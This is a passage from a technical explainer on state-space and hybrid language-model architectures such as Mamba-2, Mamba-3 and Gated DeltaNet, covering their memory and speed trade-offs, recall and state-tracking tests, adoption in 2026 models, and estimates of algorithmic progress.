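This looks a lot like attention. C_t acts as the query, B_i as the key and x_i as the value, and the product C_t · B_i scores how well they match. There are two differences. The formula leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one, and it multiplies each score by the decay since token i. For the earlier example, the decay factors form the table

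| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

and multiplying its last row by the inputs 4, 0 and 2 gives 3 again.

Researchers had already studied attention without softmax under the name linear attention. Without softmax, the multiplications can be grouped either way, so (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV). The first form compares every pair of tokens, so its compute grows quadratically with sequence length, as in standard attention. The second sums the products of keys and values into a fixed-size matrix, the state. Mamba-2 is linear attention with decay, and both forms give the same answer.

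Mamba-2's training algorithm combines the recurrent and pairwise forms. It cuts the text into chunks, computes the pairwise form within each chunk by matrix multiplication, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. If the chunk length, state size and head width are all N, a text of T tokens takes about 8TN² operations per head, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the text's length. Dao and Gu found that the algorithm ran 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed states at least 8 times larger. Their layer was as fast as well-optimized attention at about 2,000 tokens and 6 times faster at 16,000.

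### The gated delta rule

Linear attention stores associations between keys and values, such as a person and the city where they live. Its state is a matrix S, and for each token it adds the value v multiplied by the key k:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Multiplying S by a key reads out the value stored under it. This works as long as the keys are at right angles to each other, and at most d keys of dimension d can be. Adding a new association doesn't remove the old one, so if the person moves, both cities stay in the state. Mamba-2's decay removes old information, but it weakens every association at once.

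The delta rule first reads out the value stored under the new key, removes it, and then writes the new one:

S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to replace. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined this rule with Mamba-2's decay factor α:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

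For a small example, let each value be a single number and use the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1). Storing 5 under k₁ and 3 under k₂ gives S = (5, 3). Now the text replaces the 5 with a 7. With β = 1, the four rules give:

| Update rule | Reading k₁ | Reading k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 12 | 3 |
| Decay only, α = 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Delta rule | 7 | 3 |
| Gated delta rule, α = 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 |

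Only the delta rule gets both values right. The gate is useful when the topic changes and most of the state is out of date, because an α near 0 clears everything in one step. The delta rule alone can clear only one key at a time. When nothing needs clearing, the model can set α close to 1.

A third key must overlap with the first two, since the keys here have only two dimensions. Storing 10 under k₃ = (0.6, 0.8) changes the state from (7, 3) to (9.04, 5.72). Reading with k₃ returns the correct value, 10, but reading with k₁ now returns 9.04 instead of 7. The gated delta rule makes better use of a limited memory but doesn't enlarge it.

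The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, on the squared error between S k and v, with β as the step size. So the layer in effect trains a tiny network on the text while processing it.

Yang and colleagues tested the rules by hiding a number in a long text and checking whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could repeat it. At 4,000 tokens, their Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 56% for Mamba-2 and 19% for the delta rule without a gate. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 30%.

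### What Mamba-3 changes

Mamba-2's simplifications made training faster, but the model leaves most of the chip idle when it generates text. By 2026, developers were using much more of their compute to generate text, both for users and for reinforcement learning. In *Mamba-3* (March 2026), Lahoti, Li and colleagues, including Gu and Dao, designed the next version around generation, with three changes to Mamba-2.

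The first change is to the discretization. Over a time step, the equation adds up the input's effect at every moment. Mamba-2 uses the value at the end of the step for the whole step. Mamba-3 uses a weighted average of the values at both ends, which Lahoti and colleagues call the exponential-trapezoidal rule:

h_t = exp(ΔA) h_{t−1} + (1 − λ)Δ exp(ΔA) B_{t−1}x_{t−1} + λΔ B_t x_t

Here A, Δ and λ depend on the current token, and setting λ to 1 gives Mamba-2's rule. In the earlier example with a constant input, the exact factor was 0.72 and Mamba-2's rule gave 1. With λ = ½, the new rule gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, which cuts the error from 39% to 4%.

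The rule more likely helps because each update now combines two neighboring tokens than because it is more accurate. It is accurate only when λ stays near ½, and the models did better when λ was learned without that restriction. Earlier models needed a separate short convolution to combine neighboring tokens, but Mamba-3 does without one. In models with 440 million parameters, the new rule by itself lowered perplexity from 16.68 to 16.49. Adding learned constants (biases) to B and C lowered it to 15.72, and putting the short convolution back raised it to 15.85. The biases therefore account for most of the improvement, at least when combined with the new rule.

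The second change lets the state rotate. This helps with parity, the task of reporting whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Mamba-2 can only multiply its state by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks the state but never reverses it. It can add up the 1s and work out the answer from the total, but this fails on long texts. Rotation makes the task easy. The state can be an arrow that starts out pointing right and turns 180° for each 1 and not at all for each 0. After 1, 0, 1, 1 it has turned three times and points left, so the count is odd. Turns of 120° would track the remainder when the count is divided by 3 in the same way.

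Mathematically, a rotating state is a state of complex numbers. S4 used complex numbers, and Mamba dropped them because they didn't seem to help with text. Mamba-3 brings them back with little extra computation. Between the token that writes something to a rotating state and the token that reads it, the state turns by the sum of the angles in between. Mamba-3 gets the same result without rotating the state, by rotating each token's B and C by the running total of the angles up to that token. Many Transformers rotate their queries and keys in a similar way to mark positions, but they use fixed angles, whereas Mamba-3's angles depend on the text.

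Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones, on a scale where guessing scores about 0:

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 1 | 48 | 1 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 99 | 88 |
| Gated DeltaNet, modified | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The arithmetic is modular, meaning that numbers wrap around as on a clock. The modified Gated DeltaNet, which lets β go up to 2 so that it can reverse the sign of a stored value, did slightly better than Mamba-3. Rotation is therefore one of several ways to track a changing state. This skill may help with real work, such as keeping track of brackets in a program, but that is still a guess.

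The third change increases the computation the chip does for each byte it reads. To produce a token, a Mamba-2 head reads its state of N × P numbers, where P is the width of the head, and adds the product of one B vector and one input vector. By the paper's formulas, with N = 128, P = 64 and 2-byte numbers, this takes 40,896 FLOP and moves 17,026 bytes, or 2.4 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to run at full speed.

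Mamba-3's multi-input, multi-output version (MIMO) uses R input vectors and R versions each of B and C, but keeps the state the same size. With R = 4, the head does 3.4 times as much arithmetic (139,008 FLOP) for only 11% more memory traffic (18,946 bytes). At 7.3 FLOP per byte, it still uses very little of the chip's arithmetic capacity, so the extra arithmetic takes almost no extra time. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) had already built a multi-input, multi-output model in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, but they were trying to simplify S4 and train it with scans.

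Arithmetic limits training speed, so the extra arithmetic in MIMO slows training. A simple implementation would take R² times as much arithmetic, but using shorter chunks reduces this to R times. In practice, the training software for these layers ran about half as fast with R = 4.

### How much better Mamba-3 is

Lahoti and colleagues trained models of four sizes on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 2,000 tokens at a time, and averaged their accuracy on seven benchmarks:

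| Model | 180 million | 440 million | 880 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 42.8% | 49.6% | 52.8% | 55.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 42.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 43.2% | 49.7% | 53.7% | 55.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 43.4% | 49.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3 with MIMO | 43.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 57.6% |

MIMO added parameters, so the feed-forward blocks were narrowed to keep the totals equal. The models rank in the same order at almost every size, which makes the ranking more believable, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points could come from the random seed.

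At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 with MIMO had a perplexity of 10.24, compared with 10.51 for the Transformer, so its loss was 0.026 lower. By the corrected scaling law, a Transformer would need about 1.3 times the compute to improve that much. This figure is rough because the law was fitted to other data. MIMO's slower training also offsets some of the gain. The largest of these runs used only about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/500,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

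The gains in generation are larger. On one H100 with 128 conversations, each with a prompt of 16,384 tokens and an answer of the same length, Mamba-3 took 141 seconds and its MIMO version took 152. Llama-3.2-1B, a Transformer of similar size, took 977 seconds. At 512 tokens the three were about equal, and the Transformer was faster at reading the prompt at every length. Part of the Transformer's slowdown at 16,384 tokens comes from running out of memory, since the 128 caches would need about 137 GB by the end and the chip has 80 GB.

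Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 with MIMO matches Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state size and so has half the latency. But in their own timings, one update took 0.137 milliseconds for Mamba-3 with the smaller state and 0.203 milliseconds for Mamba-2 with the larger one, a saving of about a third. Some of that saving may come from better programming, because they wrote new, highly tuned software for Mamba-3 but used the existing public software for Mamba-2.

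### How much memory a fixed state saves

Take a Transformer with 64 layers that stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per number:

64 × (1,024 + 1,024) × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB per token

A text of 262,144 tokens then needs 64 GiB.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Alibaba released in August 2026, has these dimensions, but it uses attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its model card lists 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers each for those layers, which gives the 1,024. The card also lists 24 query heads, but the cache doesn't store queries. With 16 attention layers, the cache takes 64 KiB per token, or 16 GiB for the full text.

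The other 48 layers use Gated DeltaNet. Each has 48 heads with a state of 128 × 128 numbers. A configuration file for this family of models on Hugging Face sets the state to 4 bytes per number, so the fixed state takes

48 × 48 × 128 × 128 × 4 = 151 million bytes, or 144 MiB

The fixed state takes 144 MiB, less than 1% of the cache for the full text. For short texts, the state is larger than the cache. Replacing 48 attention layers saves 192 KiB per token, so the model has to read 768 tokens before the saving equals the size of the state.

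The hybrid's smaller cache lets a chip serve more people at once. The weights take 54 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. On a chip with 288 GB of memory, such as the TPU 8i, the remaining memory can hold the caches for 3 conversations of 262,144 tokens if every layer uses attention, and for 13 with the hybrid. Storing the cache at 1 byte per number would roughly double both figures.

The hybrid's cache still grows with every token, but at a quarter of the all-attention version's rate. It reaches 61 GiB at a million tokens, the longest text Qwen says the model can handle. If all 64 layers used Gated DeltaNet, the state would take 192 MiB for a text of any length.

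## How to test whether a state-space model can replace a Transformer

A state-space model saves memory by keeping a fixed-size state, which discards information, so using less memory isn't enough to show that it can replace a Transformer. A tester can first compare the two models' loss at equal compute, then check exact recall, the tracking of changing states, performance on long texts, and finally speed when serving users. All of these tests are needed because models often pass one and fail another.

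### Loss at equal compute

A state-space model can rank below a Transformer when both train on the same amount of data, but above it when both use the same compute. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compares models of about 1 billion parameters trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. After 60 billion tokens, a pure state-space model, Mamba-2, had a slightly higher loss than a Transformer, 2.758 against 2.750. But the Transformer had used 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP and the Mamba model 3.7 × 10^20, because attention needs extra arithmetic. When the Mamba model trained on 73 billion tokens to match the Transformer's compute, its loss fell to 2.736. A hybrid with 2 attention layers and 11 Mamba layers reached 2.716. The equal-compute result matters to developers who are short of chips, and the equal-data result matters to those who are short of training text.

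A design that wins at one model size may not win at others, so the comparison has to cover several sizes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares a Transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The researchers trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and fitted the usual scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the 35 losses for each design.

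The exponents did not differ measurably. For the Transformer α was 0.252 and β was 0.213, and for the hybrid they were 0.226 and 0.219, with wide error bars. Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for all designs and fitted the rest again:

| Coefficient | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| A (model size) | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| B (data) | 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0) | 83.7 (80.2 to 87.1) |

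Only the difference in B is statistically clear. With equal exponents, it amounts to a constant-factor saving. To shrink the data penalty B/D^β to a given value, the hybrid needs

(83.7 ÷ 94.9)^(1/0.22) ≈ 0.56

times as many tokens as the Transformer, a 1.8-fold saving at any scale. A 12% difference in B turns into such a large saving because the loss falls so slowly with data. For the same reason, the saving is very uncertain. The nearest ends of the two intervals give a factor of 1.09, and the farthest ends give 3.

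Using the fit with free exponents, Merrill and colleagues also project that the saving in tokens grows with model size, from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.7-fold at 7 billion and 1.9-fold at 70 billion. If the designs differed only in B, the saving would be the same at every size, so the growth comes from the other coefficients, which the data barely constrain. At 10^22 FLOP, the same analysis estimates that the hybrid's loss is 0.042 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The projections are therefore not good evidence that hybrids' advantage will grow.

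The full-scale run supports a saving of similar size. Olmo Hybrid 7B and the earlier Olmo 3 7B each trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer, savings of 1.5-fold and 2-fold. Training compute that grows 5× a year increases by those factors in three to five months. The fitted laws predicted the final losses of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. For a 32-billion-parameter Transformer, the error was 1.7%, or about 0.03 in loss, which is as large as the difference in loss between the two smaller models.

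Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on the most recent 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, so the experiment compares two ways of reducing the compute that attention needs.

The hybrid did not keep its lead through all of post-training, for which Merrill and colleagues reused the recipe they had developed for Olmo 3. After the last stage, the hybrid was 4.5 points ahead of Olmo 3 on MMLU but scored 10.1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with Olmo 3's 23.5. They expect data chosen for the hybrid to help, which is plausible but untested.

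### Copying and exact recall

A model can have a low loss and still have a poor memory. When Bae and colleagues fine-tuned their equal-compute models to summarize government reports, the Mamba model scored 13.1 and the Transformer 20.6, even though Mamba had the lower loss. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, Mamba scored 36.5 and the Transformer 51.9. The hybrid came close to the Transformer on both, with 19.6 and 51.7.

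Counting shows why a fixed state must eventually fail at copying. There are V^L different texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. To reproduce any of them, a model has to be in a different state after reading each one, which takes

L × log₂(V) bits

A Transformer's cache grows with L and can keep up. A fixed state cannot, however well training uses it.

In current models, the number of bits in the state sets a very high limit on how many tokens it can store. Qwen3.8-27B's Gated DeltaNet layers have a combined state of 144 MiB, or 1.2 billion bits. An arbitrary token from its 248,320-token vocabulary takes 17.9 bits, so the state could in principle hold 67 million tokens.

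Real models fail much earlier. Each Gated DeltaNet head in Qwen3.8-27B can store only 128 values before their keys start to overlap, and the model has to select what to keep before it receives the question. Merrill and colleagues gave small models a list of 0s and 1s and asked for one entry. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pure Gated DeltaNet model was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128. A few hundred numbers can hold 128 bits, so the model had not learned to store and find the entries reliably. The Transformer stayed nearly perfect, and the hybrid made no errors.

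A good recall test uses random strings, because a model can guess much of ordinary text without remembering it. At a loss of 2 nats per token, a token carries only about 2.9 bits that the model could not predict. The question should come after the text, so that the model can't store only the answer. The test should also vary the number of items to recall as well as the length of the text. Finding one number in a long stretch of filler is the easiest version, since the model has to keep only one item.

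### Tracking a changing state

Attention also has a weakness, which the shell game illustrates. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times. The ball's final position depends on every swap and the order of the swaps. Attention can look up any swap, but it combines what it finds as a weighted sum, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through the sequence. Earlier proofs, which Merrill and colleagues review, show that a Transformer of fixed depth can't solve this task at every length if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

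S4 and Mamba have the same limitation. Gated DeltaNet can avoid it with the doubled update (β up to 2) that solved parity in the Mamba-3 tests. Suppose a state holds the values (5, 3), the next token's key is (1, −1)/√2, and there is nothing new to write. The ordinary delta rule replaces both values with their average, giving (4, 4), so the difference between them is lost. The doubled update swaps them, giving (3, 5).

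Merrill and colleagues tested how well models track changing values, using short programs that repeatedly swap five variables. With the doubled update, the pure Gated DeltaNet model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect up to 128 swaps, while the Transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without it, the pure Gated DeltaNet model scored 22% at 128 swaps, about chance. They then combined tracking with recall in programs that swap several pointers and use one to look up an entry in a long list. Only the hybrid with the doubled update solved this task at every length they tried. The Transformer failed at tracking the pointers, and the pure Gated DeltaNet model failed at recalling the list.

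The proofs apply to a model that has to answer immediately. A Transformer can instead write down the ball's position after each swap, as reasoning models do, and work out each new position from the last one it wrote. That uses more tokens, so the fixed-state layers may save inference compute here without making new tasks possible.

Something about Gated DeltaNet other than state tracking probably explains most of Olmo Hybrid's lower loss. Merrill and colleagues theorize that state tracking could help because text may contain many small tasks, and a design that can represent more of them exactly should need fewer examples to learn them. But their own experiments don't fit this theory well. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without the doubled update scored 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte on natural text (lower is better), and the Transformer scored 0.682. The doubling therefore made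 little difference on natural text, although it made a great difference in the swapping test.

### Long texts and the role of the fixed-state layers

Pure state-space models do badly on long texts. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter state-space model trained with about as much compute as the Olmo models, on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks at controlled lengths. It scored 68 at 4,000 tokens, 24 at 16,000 and 0 at 64,000, while Olmo Hybrid scored 93, 90 and 85. Falcon Mamba was trained on different data, so its design isn't the only possible cause of this very large gap.

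At 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the two models used different methods to adapt to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the change of layers accounts for 6 of the 14 points. The other 8 came from removing the position signals from the attention layers.

In some hybrids, the fixed-state layers carry hardly any long-range information. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer and six hybrids with up to 217 million parameters. Every second layer in the hybrids used full attention, which can draw on all earlier tokens. The other layers used a sliding window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or one of three fixed-state designs, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. All seven models reached nearly the same loss. The researchers then limited one kind of layer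 at a time to about the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions on long texts much worse, but limiting the others changed little, even when they used Gated DeltaNet.

The choice of lower-compute layer affected how fast the models learned. Hybrids with a 2,048-token window were the slowest to learn long-range retrieval, apparently because the window already held most of the information they needed, so training put little pressure on the full-attention layers to use earlier text. With enough training, the designs reached similar performance. Olmo 3's window is twice as long, so part of Olmo Hybrid's advantage over it on long texts may come from Olmo 3 being an unusually weak baseline.

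These results come from small models in which half the layers used full attention, so the models relied little on the fixed-state layers for memory. Training also used 16,000-token texts from the start, whereas developers usually train on short texts first. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) followed the usual order with models of up to 1 billion parameters. After training on 4,000-token texts, hybrids with a 128-token sliding window handled longer texts better than fixed-state hybrids did. After further training at 32,000 tokens, the fixed-state hybrids did better. Using a longer window during this second stage helped the sliding-window hybrids catch up.

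Sliding windows look strongest when compared with fixed-state layers added to an already trained Transformer. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen such conversions with a simpler method that needs no training, a sliding window in which each token attends only to the first 4 tokens of the text and the 60 most recent. The sliding window kept 99% of the original models' average score on six common benchmarks, matching the best conversion and beating most of them.

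That result reflects the benchmarks as much as the designs, because a test on which a model with a 64-token memory loses 1% can't show whether a model remembers anything. When the models had to write out solutions to school math problems, the same 64-token window cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.6 to 0. With a 512-token window it scored 41.7, while the best converted model scored 29.6. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues did not test models that have fixed-state layers from the start, so these results don't apply directly to such models.

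The ratio of attention to recurrent layers in a hybrid matters less than having some of both. Bae and colleagues got their lowest loss, 2.725, with equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers, but a model with one attention layer for about every five Mamba layers reached 2.735 and ran much faster. At 1 billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues found that three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer worked slightly better than one or seven. Both groups got their best results with attention layers spread through the network, and Bae and colleagues found that putting one at the front made a hybrid worse than a plain Transformer.

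### Speed and memory in service

The last test is to run the model under realistic service conditions, at the context lengths its users need. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens. At shorter lengths, the fixed-size state brings little benefit.

Merrill and colleagues measured how fast their two models generate text for reinforcement learning on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips:

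| Tokens per second | 4,000-token context | 32,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2,164 | 1,247 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 3,077 | 1,422 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, without compilation | 1,565 | 1,066 |

The last row is there because the hybrid's scores dropped sharply when the serving software compiled the model, a standard way to speed it up. Merrill and colleagues suspect that small rounding errors build up as the layers repeatedly update their state. Turning compilation off fixed the scores but made the hybrid slower than Olmo 3. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers gave similar scores with compilation on, so the problem is probably temporary and due to immature software. A speed test should therefore check output quality in the same run.

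The result also depends on which Transformer the hybrid is compared with. Olmo 3 7B keeps 32 sets of keys and values per layer, while many current Transformers keep 8. With 8, the cache of a full-attention layer would be a quarter of the size, and the hybrid's memory advantage would shrink. The hybrid could still hold 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens at once on 64 chips, while Olmo 3 needed 96.

Coding agents add a complication because they send the same long conversation again with each request. A service can keep the KV cache from the previous request and reuse it up to the first token that differs. A fixed-size state mixes all the tokens together, so the software has to save copies of it along the way. For Qwen3.8-27B, one copy takes as much memory as the cache for 2,304 tokens. Kimi (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in the announcement of its hybrid model Kimi K3 and describes writing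 new software to handle it. More than 90% of the input in its coding traffic is reused, and customers pay a tenth of the normal price for that input, so a hybrid that handled reuse badly could lose its cost advantage.

### What developers have adopted

No leading open model has replaced attention completely. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts Mamba and two similar designs without attention at under 15 billion parameters. Hybrids have become common and very large. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists their layers and cache sizes:

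| Model (2026) | Fixed-state layers | Attention layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, August | 48 | 16 full | 64 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | 48 | 12 full | 12 KiB |
| Kimi K3, July | 69 | 24 full | 27 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 69 | 24 sparse | 33 KiB |
| MiniMax M3, June | 0 | 3 full, 57 sparse | 120 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April | 0 | 61 compressed | 9.6 KiB |

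Alibaba has kept three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer from Qwen3-Next through Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8. Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from 2025, introduced a version of Gated DeltaNet in which each channel of the state decays at its own rate, and Kimi K3 uses that design at 2.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses Mamba-2. Ling 2.5, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, has the smallest share of attention layers, with one for every seven layers of a simpler linear attention.

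MiniMax, by contrast, built MiniMax-01 on linear attention in early 2025 but returned to full attention in M2 later that year. M3 then moved to sparse attention, in which a small part of each layer scores all the earlier tokens and the main attention reads only the best matches. DeepSeek's V4 models combine sparse attention with compression, which merges the keys and values of neighboring tokens into fewer entries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the smallest cache in the table even though it has no fixed-state layers, so a developer doesn't need a state-space model to process long texts efficiently.

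Sparse attention can also be combined with fixed-state layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how K3.1 Pro kept K3's fixed-state layers and made the other 24 layers sparse, so that each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones. At a million tokens that is one in 512, but memory traffic falls by much less. The cache grew by 6 KiB per token, or 256 bytes per sparse layer, presumably to store the numbers the selection step reads. K3 read 1,152 bytes per token in each of those layers. If the selection step reads its 256 bytes for every earlier token, the traffic falls about 4.5-fold.

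Sliding-window attention also remains popular. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 mix it with full attention, as do large open models that Meta and Thinking Machines Lab released in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the layer designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those models has fixed-state layers. The companies' open models are weak evidence, because they are smaller and serve other purposes.

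Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid can come close to the frontier. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much the fixed-state layers contributed. Kimi says K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, but that figure also reflects a new mixture-of-experts design, new connections between layers, and better data and training methods.

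Adoption is weak evidence that fixed-state layers make models more capable, because a developer would choose them for cheaper inference even if they only matched attention in quality. The reported savings are also hard to attribute to these layers. Ling 2.5's developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens, but Raschka points out that this compares two complete systems with different numbers of active parameters. Cheaper inference can still improve a model indirectly, because the same budget allows longer reasoning and more attempts during reinforcement learning.

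## How to measure what compute, data and algorithms each contributed

Olmo Hybrid needed 35% to 49% fewer tokens than its predecessor, and its developers could measure the difference because they trained both models themselves. Nobody has run such a comparison for AI progress as a whole. Researchers instead fit formulas to past models, retrain old designs alongside new ones, or track the price of a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

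### Fitting a formula to past models

The usual starting point is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who gathered data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law with two extra factors:

L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

The factors q_N and q_D measure how effectively a model uses each parameter and each token, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. If later models have a lower loss than their size and data predict, the fit attributes the difference to these factors. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.83× a year, or about 22,000× over the period. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year.

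The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods instead let developers use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of extra data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

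There is some evidence for the second kind of error. Controlled experiments give a data exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. A 1% lower loss is equivalent to 2.7% more data when β is 0.37 and 28% more when β is 0.04, so the lower exponent makes the same improvement in loss look like far more progress. Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the fit overstates the growth rate about ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce 2.83× a year to 1.12×.

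The error is probably smaller than ninefold. Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a correlation of −0.5 between data and unobserved quality made true progress of 45% a year look like 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 made it look like 16.5%. Those results depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much quality varies among developers, but they make a two- or threefold error more plausible than a ninefold one.

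### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation avoids the selection problem. The researcher retrains a model without one of its improvements and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
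| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Marking positions by rotation instead of adding sine waves | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

These gains overlap, so the combined improvement was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying them. Both figures compare a modern Transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before Transformers. Reversing only four of the changes made after 2017 should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but raised it by 1.33. A likely reason is that designers choose components to suit each other, so removing one from a modern design hurts more than adding it to an old design would have helped. The size of the overlap is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from fitted curves,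 while individual training runs give 2.7.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other work for improvements they had not tested: 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. This brought the combined gain to about 76×. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000× is about 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with compute

Their explanation for the gap is that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and fitted a curve to each, where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid:

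Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Most other improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

The curves have to extend to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of 2023's notable models, to explain progress up to that year. At that compute, the Transformer formula gives an avoidable loss of 0.76. The LSTM formula reaches the same loss at 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,600 times as much.

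Gundlach and colleagues' own total is 3,360×. They attribute 352× to replacing LSTMs with Transformers and 3.7× to Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data. The remaining 2.6× comes from improvements that don't depend on scale, including mixtures of experts. Shares of a product have to be calculated from logarithms, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain:

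ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

The weak point is the extrapolation from the experiments to the scale of training in 2023. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10^17 FLOP. Reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and the LSTM curve must extend more than three orders of magnitude beyond that to match the Transformer's loss. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause very large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% and held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also acknowledge that better training settings for large LSTMs might exist, which would shrink the gap.

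The Chinchilla figure is uncertain too. It depends on the assumption that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, and it uses the original coefficients from Hoffmann and colleagues. The corrected coefficients give about 2.4× instead of 3.7×.

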